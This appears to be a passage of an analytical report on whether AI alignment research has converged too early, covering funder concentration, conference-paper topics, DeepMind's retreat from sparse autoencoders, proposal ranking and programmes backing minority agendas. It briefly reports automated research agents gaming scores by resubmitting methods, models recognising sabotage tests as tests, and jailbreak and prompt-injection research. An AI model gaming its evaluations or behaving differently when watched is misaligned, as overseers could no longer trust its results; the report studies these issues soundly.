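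Its share should fall to about 54 percent in 2026, even though it expects to more than double its giving, because the other funders together expect to give more than five times what they gave in 2025. On the scale used for the wheat funders, where a monopoly scores 1, the listed funders scored 0.54 in 2025 and would score about 0.33 in 2026.

Most of this money isn't open to general applications. Only six of the 13 funders accept them, and those six expect to provide $142 million in 2026, about 8 percent of the total. The larger funders mostly find projects through their own research or invite proposals on topics they have chosen. One team at Coefficient accepts applications outside its usual calls, so the share open to general applications is somewhat higher than 8 percent. Still, a researcher whose idea fits no funder's call has far fewer than 13 places to apply.

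### How reliable the shares are

Coefficient's 72 percent share for 2025 changes little under other ways of counting its funding. Its $409 million consists of $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Counting only the AI fund lowers its share to 67 percent. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, which would give it 69 percent.

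The figure for 2026 is much less certain because Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including biological ones. If the general fund makes up about a fifth of its giving, as in 2025, its share of the AI safety total would be about 48 percent.

The forecasts for other funders could be too high. Manifund took its $200 million forecast for Longview from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but it had not published a list of them by November. If the foundation gives only $130 million and Longview only matches its 2025 total, Coefficient's share would be 63 percent.

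Promised money also doesn't always arrive. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it started in 2022. It had made only $18.7 million in itemised grants to AI safety when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money. Coefficient's public record for 2026 listed $287 million by November. Three large grants it had announced but not listed bring the total to about $527 million, though one of them covers two years.

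The table counts some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, $25.6 million over three years, and a fund that closed in August 2026 put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. These overlaps are too small to change the overall pattern of funding.

The funders are also less separate than they look, which is a bigger problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, but Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both sums to Coefficient's total raises its expected share only from 54 to 56 percent, but his contributions leave fewer large pools of money that don't depend on him.

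The funders also share some advisers. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its safety grants, and the head of one of the smaller funds is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. This is a mild version of the wheat foundations' problem. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve recommenders in 2026 and Lightcone Commons has named fifteen evaluators, so at these two funds more people judge applications than provide the money.

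The OpenAI Foundation, the largest new funder, has a different kind of dependence because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies whose systems the research is meant to make safe. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and Coefficient says that by default it gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in.

### Company and government spending

Manifund's totals leave out most of what companies and governments spend. No complete figures exist, but a rough estimate is possible.

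Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £50 million ($62 million) a year. Canada has promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia has promised A$29.9 million over four. The United States and the European Union have smaller programmes. ARIA, a British research agency, has set aside £59 million for work on guaranteed-safe AI. If ARIA spends that over four years, government spending totals roughly $100 million a year. Some of this pays for work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which is not alignment research.

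Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so staff numbers have to be used instead. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up under 5 percent of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares, and under 1 percent at one. A September 2025 count included only 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. That is probably too low, since Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic alone. Its estimates for iterative alignment and safeguards add up to about 600 people, most of them presumably at companies.

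If each of these people cost $500,000 to $1 million in pay and computing, companies would have spent $45 million to $600 million on safety in 2025. The whole field, including government money, would have spent about $710 million to $1.27 billion, and Coefficient would have provided 32 to 58 percent of it. The range is wide mainly because people disagree about whether training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as alignment research.

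For a researcher outside the companies, 72 percent is still the more relevant figure. A company's safety budget mostly pays its own employees, and researchers Coefficient has turned down can't apply for it. Companies sometimes support outsiders, and this support is growing. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years.

### What the conference papers study

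The largest data set on what the field studies comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which examined whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. To find out, Silva sorted 69,290 papers by topic. They came from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. None of the safety papers named Black communities in their abstracts.

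A language model did the sorting in two steps:

1. It read each paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. When it was unsure, it was to choose safety or ethics, so that few relevant papers would be lost. It put 3,172 papers in safety.
2. A newer version of the model read those papers again with more detailed instructions. It dropped papers in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182, and gave each of these one main topic from a list of 19.

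Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398) made up 72 percent of the safety papers. Alignment training is roughly what Arb Research calls iterative alignment. Agent foundations had 37 papers in six years, and control had two.

On the scale used for the funders, these 19 topics score 0.20, so the papers are much less concentrated than the money. But Arb Research splits interpretability into 14 agendas, and spreading the interpretability papers evenly over these would lower the score to 0.09.

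The field also grew enormously, from 34 safety papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, which makes changes in the shares easy to misread. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers to 0.6 percent, and Silva writes that it "almost disappeared". Converting the shares back into papers tells a different story:

| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 papers (55.9%) | About 417 papers (32.5%) |
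| Attacking, defending, training and testing models | 6 papers (18%) | About 770 papers (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 papers (17.6%) | 8 papers (0.6%) |
| Everything else | 3 papers (9%) | About 90 papers (7%) |

Agent foundations had about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. It had 23 in the four years between, or about six a year, so its output stayed about the same while the field grew, and its share fell. Interpretability also lost share, even though it had more than 20 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The 2020 shares are not very reliable, because they are based on only 34 papers, and one paper more or less would change a share by three percentage points. Silva marks the early years as unstable for this reason.

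An approach that stays the same size has not necessarily lost funding, but it may have missed out on new funding and students. This may or may not have harmed the field.

### How far to trust the sorting

Silva checked the results by having a language model from another developer repeat both steps on samples of several hundred papers. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper after the first step, and 85 percent of the time on which group of topics it belonged to.

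The two models also agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. Most papers pass that check, so two models answering at random in the same proportions would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only 0.46 for this check, compared with 0.83 for the groups of topics.

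One of the study's authors then reviewed the papers on which the models disagreed. The author agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on whether safety or ethics was central, but in only 12 of 30 cases on the first step. In the other 18, the original model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped. This is to be expected, since the model was instructed to keep doubtful papers, and the second step should have removed many of them.

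The large shares are therefore probably about right, given Silva's definitions, but the small ones are less reliable. If the two models put 15 percent of papers in different groups, misclassifying a handful of papers could easily double or halve the 2025 total for agent foundations. Both models also followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that the instructions were right.

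The number of papers counted as safety research also depends heavily on the definition of safety. Silva counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller, who had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, also counted general work on making AI systems robust. They classified 1,882 of the papers that appear in both data sets as safety research, but Silva classified only 27 percent of those as safety in the first step.

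### What the conferences leave out

The study covers only the main programmes of conferences, not workshops, journals, papers that no conference has accepted, company reports or online forums. This is a serious gap for alignment research. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work appears in the 60-page documents it publishes with new models. Researchers in agent foundations often write for forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

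Silva's data set is most clearly incomplete on control, where it has two papers from six years, while Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work from a single year. Part of the difference arises because Silva assigns each paper one main topic, and a paper on control could also count as monitoring or red-teaming. But a data set with only two papers on one of the field's best-known agendas can't give a full picture of the field's work.

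The 2025 survey searched more widely. According to its *Methodology* page, the team gathered every post on the Alignment Forum, every paper on the main preprint server that mentioned "AI alignment" or "AI safety", and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links, and the team reviewed those that remained by hand. They asked 50 researchers to check the sections closest to their own work.

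Theory has a larger share in the survey. The nine theoretical agendas, including agent foundations, account for 65 of its roughly 800 links, or 8 percent. Agent foundations alone has only ten, a little over 1 percent, which is about twice its share of conference papers in 2025 but still very small. The survey leaves out most work on policy and misuse, and the team admits that it mainly captures problems that people can already write papers about. It also lists only a selection of links, so these shares are only a rough check.

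### New organisations and old approaches

An online database of the field's history, compiled in 2026, seems to show an even bigger move away from theory. It covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations. The category "foundations and strategy", which includes agent foundations and broad thinking about AI risk, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6 percent from 2024 onwards.

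Again the share fell much more than the number, from six of the nine events in the early period (67 percent) to about five of the 82 later events, excluding grants (6 percent). The compiler also warns that event counts depend partly on how thorough the search was, and the search was much more thorough for recent years.

Staff numbers are better evidence of a real decline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which had led work on agent foundations for years, turned to communications and policy in 2024. According to the count from September 2025, it had ten technical staff before the change. The same count lists a total of eight people at the three remaining organisations devoted to agent foundations, out of about 620 at all active technical safety organisations. The count misses many university researchers, but it suggests that the agenda lost more than half of its dedicated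 staff while its few conference papers kept appearing.

Over the same period, the number of organisations grew quickly. The database lists 24 new ones in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. Many have between one and five staff. A new organisation doesn't necessarily bring a new approach. Of the new organisations the database names, six work on interpretability, which was already the most common topic at conferences, and several others test models or protect them from attack. One exception is LawZero, which is developing an AI that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, an early member of the Canadian neural network programme, launched it in 2025.

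### Whether the funders' money explains the topics

The data don't strongly support the idea that one dominant funder has pushed the field towards a few topics. No source breaks down the funders' giving by approach. The survey did not collect amounts, but it names funders for most agendas and lists Coefficient under at least 25 of them. These range from interpretability and red-teaming to the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme with about three people. In 2025 Coefficient also offered $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. In this respect it resembles the wheat ministry, although it may give far more to some agendas than to others. Coefficient also paid for the survey, and work in this field that does not depend on its funding is hard to find.

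Much of the growth in conference papers probably came from researchers at universities and companies whom the safety funders don't pay. The number of safety papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 580 to 1,282, while staff at technical safety organisations have been growing by about 21 percent a year. University and company researchers already working on language models could take up red-teaming or alignment training without changing their work much.

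The database records only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, the topic with the most conference papers, whereas investors put $50 million into one interpretability company, Goodfire. The grant records are far from complete, but companies clearly pay for a lot of this research themselves. They also have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions and resist attack, so their needs may have influenced the conference papers more than any grant-maker's preferences did.

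## Whether alignment research has converged too early

The evidence that Coefficient Giving pushed alignment research to converge too early is weak, but the field may still have done so, since this can happen without any funder pushing it. Critics of alignment research also complain that its leading agendas rest on the same few assumptions, and that newcomers join these agendas instead of starting their own.

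### Assumptions the leading agendas share

Most large alignment agendas assume that future AI systems will resemble today's language models. Interpretability researchers design their tools for neural networks, and chain-of-thought monitoring works only if models reason in words people can follow. If companies switched to a very different kind of AI, much of this work could lose its value at once.

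Many agendas also assume that dangerous behaviour will show up in tests. Iterative alignment depends on this assumption as much as red-teaming does, because developers can only train away faults they notice. The assumption is doubtful, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes a British government test of whether models would sabotage safety research. None did so unprompted. But in one part of the test, the models had to continue transcripts in which sabotage had already begun, and when asked, every model identified all of those transcripts as tests.

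Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, disputes the assumption that alignment is a property of a single system. AI systems that each do what their users intend could still cause serious harm together, for instance through competition or feedback loops. If so, every agenda that works on one model at a time could meet its own goals without preventing that harm. Großmann accepts that alignment is still an important way to control risk and that some researchers already study groups of interacting agents. The single-system assumption is therefore less widespread than the other two.

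The danger of convergence is correlated failure. Suppose a field has ten agendas, and each has a 30 percent chance of working if a shared assumption is true and no chance if it is false. If the assumption has a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one agenda works is 68 percent. Adding more agendas of the same kind can never raise it above 70 percent. But replacing one of the ten with an agenda that doesn't need the assumption raises the field's chance to 72 percent, even if the new agenda has only a 15 percent chance of working and the one it replaced had a 21 percent chance. An approach can therefore be worth funding mainly because it would fail for different reasons.

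### What newcomers work on

People new to alignment research often start on a project someone else designed. SPAR's *Research Projects* (2026) lists 137 projects that mentors offered to beginners in spring 2026, though some were on other subjects, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Anthropic runs a similar four-month fellowship. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 93 projects that established researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research or Britain's AI Security Institute had pitched to its fellows. They report that each project was meant for one or two people with up to $15,000 a month of computing. People with only four months will tend to prefer a question with a quick, measurable answer, even if funders want something else.

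All 93 of the fellowship's projects were on control, scalable oversight or model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Control and scalable oversight were fairly small agendas in Arb Research's survey, so the fellowship isn't simply adding researchers to the largest ones. But fellows may well keep working on the topics they learned there, as most early-career computer scientists do.

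Critics also say that work that yields quick papers wins grants. This is plausible, but published papers can't show which applications funders turned down.

### Reasons researchers might rightly agree

Alignment researchers may have converged because the evidence changed. Before large language models, nobody had a capable general-purpose AI to experiment on, so theory was one of the few options. Now researchers can measure how often a model lies under pressure, so it is unsurprising that theory's share of the field shrank. But agent foundations, a theoretical approach, lost ground because other work became possible, which is a weaker reason to drop it than an experiment refuting it would have been.

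Concentrating on language models is also a reasonable bet for a small field. Many other computer scientists are looking for different ways to build AI, so alignment researchers can study the systems that companies use and switch if something better comes along. But switching takes time. When computers became fast enough for deep neural networks, AI research relied on a few people who had already worked on these networks for years.

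Some minority agendas may be small because they are bad. If someone has worked on an idea for years without persuading any colleagues to join, that is some evidence against the idea, although it would also have counted against a few of the people who kept working on neural networks when they were out of favor.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, has argued that convergence can be a good sign. He said in an interview that researchers' views tend to become more alike the longer they stay in the field. For example, he said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from very different starting points and were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where people's concepts come from.

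His argument assumes that the researchers reached their views independently. Suppose there are ten possible directions, and each of three researchers has a 30 percent chance of picking the best one and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If all three independently pick the same direction, the chance that it is the best is 86 percent. If two of them followed the first, the chance is still 30 percent.

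Most alignment researchers meet this condition only partly, because they read the same forums and many trained in the same programmes. Wentworth's example also gives little support to the leading agendas. All three men were doing theoretical work, so their agreement is at most evidence for an approach that few people now pursue.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Researchers in a locked-in field should find it hard to drop a favourite method, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped, or at least deprioritised, one in 2025.

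When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates such a list into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people recognise and so show what the model is representing.

In an earlier progress update, a Google DeepMind team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders up to larger models and doing more basic research on them. In 2024 the team also published an improved version in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues). About a year after the progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would turn to other work. Seven of the eight people who signed the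 announcement had also co-written the 2024 paper. These leaders changed their own minds, unlike in the biomedical subfields that Azoulay and his co-authors studied, where outsiders moved in after a leader died.

They had tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

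The rival method was a linear probe, essentially a perceptron that takes the model's internal activations as its input. It was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't learn the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

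The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had used them to find misleading patterns in the data, such as brackets at the end of some prompts, and had removed these patterns before they could distort the linear probe's results. They say that the comparison alone would not have changed their plans. They changed them because there had been similar failures elsewhere and few convincing successes. They still expected the method to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

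*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the other failures. Simpler methods did as well as sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that early successes kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative to compare against. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, which makes the result more believable. But the confirmation was not fully independent, since two of the five researchers also signed the DeepMind announcement.

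Other researchers followed only in part. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page in Arb Research's survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes the approach DeepMind's team moved towards as using simple tools on specific safety problems. It estimates that 30 to 60 people work this way full time, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yet work on sparse autoencoders continued. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that researchers had scaled the method up to the most advanced models even as negative results accumulated. When they tested it on artificial data whose true features they knew, it recovered only 9 percent of them.

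This is good evidence that one influential team was not locked in to its favourite tool. Drug companies tested amyloid treatments on patients for well over a decade before one slowed decline, while DeepMind's team changed course in about a year. DeepMind's experiments were much quicker than clinical trials, and its salaried researchers presumably had less to lose than an academic whose grant was for sparse autoencoders. But the team stayed in interpretability, so its change was more like a drug company switching from BACE drugs to antibodies than giving up on amyloid.

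### How well researchers can rank proposals

The field's choice of agendas depends partly on whether its researchers can recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it. Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

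Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other two researchers. Choosing at random would produce a match 50 percent of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

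Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. It helped only in the 65 of 353 comparisons made afterwards where a researcher was strongly confident. To build their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with 77 percent of those preferences, but these were the clearest cases. Funders mostly have to choose between proposals closer in quality.

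AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish most of the others from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41 percent. With only 92 pairs, however, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a score below 50 percent may be due to chance.

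In 17 percent of the disagreements between human researchers, one had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about earlier work. But more careful reading would not resolve the 23 percent that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21 percent that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, by the estimate of a commenter on *TASTE*, and some of the proposals were outside their speciality. A grant panel that takes longer would presumably agree more often. But all the proposals were for experiments, and comparing an experimental project with a theoretical one is probably harder than comparing two experiments.

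Researchers' opinions are therefore a poor substitute for trying approaches out, and a minority approach shouldn't lose its funding just because most people in the field find it unpromising. But people who want to protect minority approaches can't reliably tell which ones deserve protection either.

### What automated researchers try

If experts can't predict which ideas will work, trying more of them would help, and AI may make this cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain the model, spent about 30 minutes training it and shared the results. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

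Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. Still, running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 in model fees (about $4 an hour each), plus the computing for training, while one researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200.

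The agents tried many variations on a few ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this repetition to the dominant literature, which the agents had read before they started. On two faults, however, the agents switched methods when another one scored better.

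The human researchers' ideas were no more original than the agents'. An AI judge gave the human ideas novelty scores of 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power-seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard any idea that wasn't novel enough, the winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test of behaviour in conversation, the new power-seeking method did much better than the old one, but the new sycophancy method did worse. Agents can evidently produce unusual ideas on request, but two cases are too few to show whether this leads to better methods. Starting agents from different human ideas didn't help, although *AI Safety at the Frontier* lists varied starting points among the strengths of an earlier team of automated researchers.

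A bigger concern is that agents need a score to work towards. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and they warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge. Agents have no score to improve when a failure is rare or unknown. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better result by chance.

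Benchmarks could make experiments cheap for only some approaches to alignment, much as the plaque-forming mice did in Alzheimer's research. Companies have good reason to use agents to automate alignment research. In an early trial, agents raised the alignment score of an unfinished version of an Anthropic model to 65 percent in about 60 hours. The released version scored 72 percent. Google DeepMind's safety teams also work on automating alignment research, according to Arb Research. If automation makes measurable research far cheaper but doesn't help agent foundations research, the field will become more concentrated without anyone deciding that it should.

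Some researchers are trying to measure the harder kinds of work. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents benchmarks for the sort of argument that philosophers use, where experiments provide little feedback. Such benchmarks could help agents pursue more approaches, depending on what they reward. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which covers four areas of computer science outside alignment, scores AI agents by how closely their proposals match the papers a research community went on to publish. The agents did poorly, and were worse at matching the community's concrete approaches than its general directions. Training models to do well on such a test would teach them to share the community's existing preferences, including any mistaken ones.

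### The four tests applied to alignment

There are credible alternatives to the leading agendas. Informed researchers take both agent foundations and guaranteed-safe AI seriously, and both rely less on tests to reveal faults.

Some of the smaller approaches lack resources more than others. Agent foundations has very few dedicated staff left. Guaranteed-safe AI is also small, but with £59 million from the British government, it is not starved of funding.

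It isn't yet possible to tell whether funding rather than evidence held the alternatives back, which is the third test. Language models made experiments possible in the same years that the grants grew, so the timing fits both explanations. Funders could help by publishing anonymised records of rejected applications, which would show whether theoretical proposals fail more often than experimental ones that reviewers rate equally highly. Without those records, the claim that the field converged too early is plausible but unproven.

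No one can say yet whether an alternative approach to alignment would have worked better, because the systems that would provide the real test don't exist. In Alzheimer's research, failed trials eventually reduced the share of drugs in development that target amyloid. Alignment researchers can't count on a similar correction, because the failure that exposes a shared mistake might be the disaster they were trying to prevent.

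## Programmes that fund minority approaches to alignment

Nobody knows whether alignment research has converged too early, but several organisations have funded less common approaches as a precaution. Most of their programmes are a few years old, so there is more evidence about how they chose projects than about whether the projects worked.

### Recruiting people from outside the field

Refine was a training programme at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In 2022 it paid five people to spend three months developing their own ideas about alignment. Most training programmes match newcomers with a mentor who already has an agenda, but Refine's organiser wanted to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas". *What I Learned Running Refine* explains why the programme didn't produce any.

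By the end, two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first. The organiser scored this as zero out of five and did not plan to run a second group.

The organiser mostly blamed the programme's design. Refine had advertised on websites and in chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that already supply many alignment researchers. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and a linguist or sociologist was unlikely to hear about the programme. The organiser also thought selection should have put more weight on whether people could generate ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with working alone. Participants spent much of their time discussing the organiser's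 theories, and the organiser later thought they would have learned faster from structured exercises, an overview of existing research and practice at finding flaws in it.

None of Refine's five participants produced a radically new agenda, but the programme was too small for this to show much. Even if each participant had a 10 percent chance of producing one, a group of five would produce none 59 percent of the time. All five said Refine had been more useful than whatever they would otherwise have done, and together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. The more useful lesson is that a programme looking for unusual people will mostly miss them if it recruits in the usual places.

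PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, also looked for people from other disciplines. According to *What I Learned Running Refine*, it recruited a more varied group but had trouble recruiting from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. One would expect this from Myers's work on NIH grants, because scientists mostly apply for money to work on topics close to their own.

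Refine's organiser also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions. Such training leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation, and the organiser had a plan for tackling it directly. That is a good reason for one researcher to stop running a training programme, but not for funders to stop paying for such programmes.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

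AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, was able to start working on alignment without persuading a funder. It had been putting its profits into brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer, when it decided to work on alignment as well, concentrating on what it calls neglected approaches.

AE Studio argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches to alignment. The leading agendas may be local maxima, meaning that no small change would improve them although something much better exists elsewhere. AE Studio therefore wants to try many ideas that few others are working on, and it planned to offer small prizes for suggestions.

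AE Studio's argument requires only a "nonzero probability" that the leading agendas are stuck. That is too weak a premise to determine how much to spend, because every agenda, including the neglected ones, has some chance of being stuck. Trying many ideas also helps much less if they all depend on the same assumption and it could be wrong.

AE Studio published a list of ten ideas, which are less varied than the number suggests. Five draw on brain research:

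- copying the mechanisms behind human empathy and cooperation
- using brain-computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable
- using them to map what people value
- using brain signals to train AI systems
- bringing neuroscientists together with interpretability researchers

Three of these five need better brain-computer interfaces, so slow progress on the devices would delay all three. Another four are ways to organise or pay for safety work, such as starting safety businesses and lobbying the government for research money. The tenth is AI with provable safety properties, which is no longer especially neglected now that the British government is funding it.

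AE Studio has some evidence that outsiders can contribute quickly. Before the company began serious work on alignment, two of its engineers with no background in the subject built a framework for studying prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Their paper on it won the best paper award at a 2022 workshop on machine learning safety. But attacking models is one of the most popular topics in the field, so the prize is better evidence for hiring outsiders than for pursuing neglected approaches.

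### How one enthusiast can fund a project

The Survival and Flourishing Fund changed how reviewers' opinions are combined. It asks a group of temporary advisers, called recommenders, to assess the applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation. The figure can fall as the organisation receives more.
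2. The recommenders take turns. At each turn, an algorithm gives some money to the organisation where that recommender thinks it would do the most good.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements, revise their estimates and run the calculation again.
4. The funders decide how far to trust each recommender, and can adjust the final grants.

Suppose three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each have $100,000 to give. They score three projects by how much good the first $100,000 would do. A second $100,000 to the same project would do three quarters as much good.

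| Project | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Red-teaming | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4.0 |

A panel that averaged the recommenders' scores would give the first $100,000 to interpretability and the second to red-teaming. The last $100,000 would score 5.0 for interpretability and 4.0 for agent foundations, so agent foundations would get nothing. When the recommenders take turns, Ana funds interpretability, Ben funds red-teaming and Chloe funds agent foundations, which gets a third of the money even though two of the three recommenders think it is nearly worthless.

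The Alzheimer's Association asked reviewers to agree on a compromise score. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure, by contrast, Rachael Neve could have funded the proposals she liked from her own share.

Chloe may be wrong, and the procedure doesn't make her a better judge, but she can waste only her third of the money. Recommenders can also publicly disown a grant, and funders can give less weight to those whose choices they distrust.

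In the fund's 2025 round, twelve recommenders worked in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The fund also created a simulated recommender whose valuations were the average of everyone else's. The table shows four results from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). FAR.AI is a research organisation, ACS Research studies alignment in complex systems, and the Eisenstat programme works on agent foundations.

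| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $147,000 |

PIBBSS and ACS Research got almost everything from the three people in the Freedom track and nothing from the simulated average. This fits the example but doesn't prove it. The figures are totals for each track, so they don't show whether one person was responsible. The simulated average also accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million, and PIBBSS may have received none of that because others had already funded it.

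All but $20,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000 was a matching pledge, which the round's donor, Jaan Tallinn, pays only if other donors contribute too. Applicants could choose a pledge instead of an ordinary grant, and doing so improved their evaluation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hopes that pledges will give organisations a wider range of donors, but organisations with unpopular approaches may find those donors hard to attract.

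Seven agent foundations projects received about $1.67 million in this round, or 5 percent of the total, which is more than the subject's small share of the field would suggest. They included the CORAL laboratory, John Wentworth's research and two Agent Foundations Field Network projects. The network has since held its first seminar, which its retrospective, *AFFINE*, describes as an intensive retreat where participants taught each other and discussed the most basic difficulties of alignment.

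The seven projects would have received almost 10 percent of the money under the simulated average, so their support didn't depend on a single enthusiastic recommender. This is probably because two of the six recommenders in the Main track, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was long the main centre for agent foundations. Choosing different recommenders can evidently help a minority approach as much as changing how their scores are combined.

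### Coefficient Giving's open call

The field's largest funder first tried to widen its choice of projects by inviting applications. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it issued a $40 million call for technical research in 21 areas. Applicants started by submitting a 300-word summary, and people who had barely thought about the subject were welcome to apply. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million.

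Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that its list of research areas favoured those its evaluators knew. It marked eight areas as favourites, including four of the five on attacking models and testing their defences. It set a higher bar for three others: more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks of AI, and entirely new ways to align superintelligent AI. It advised applicants with several interests to avoid these three.

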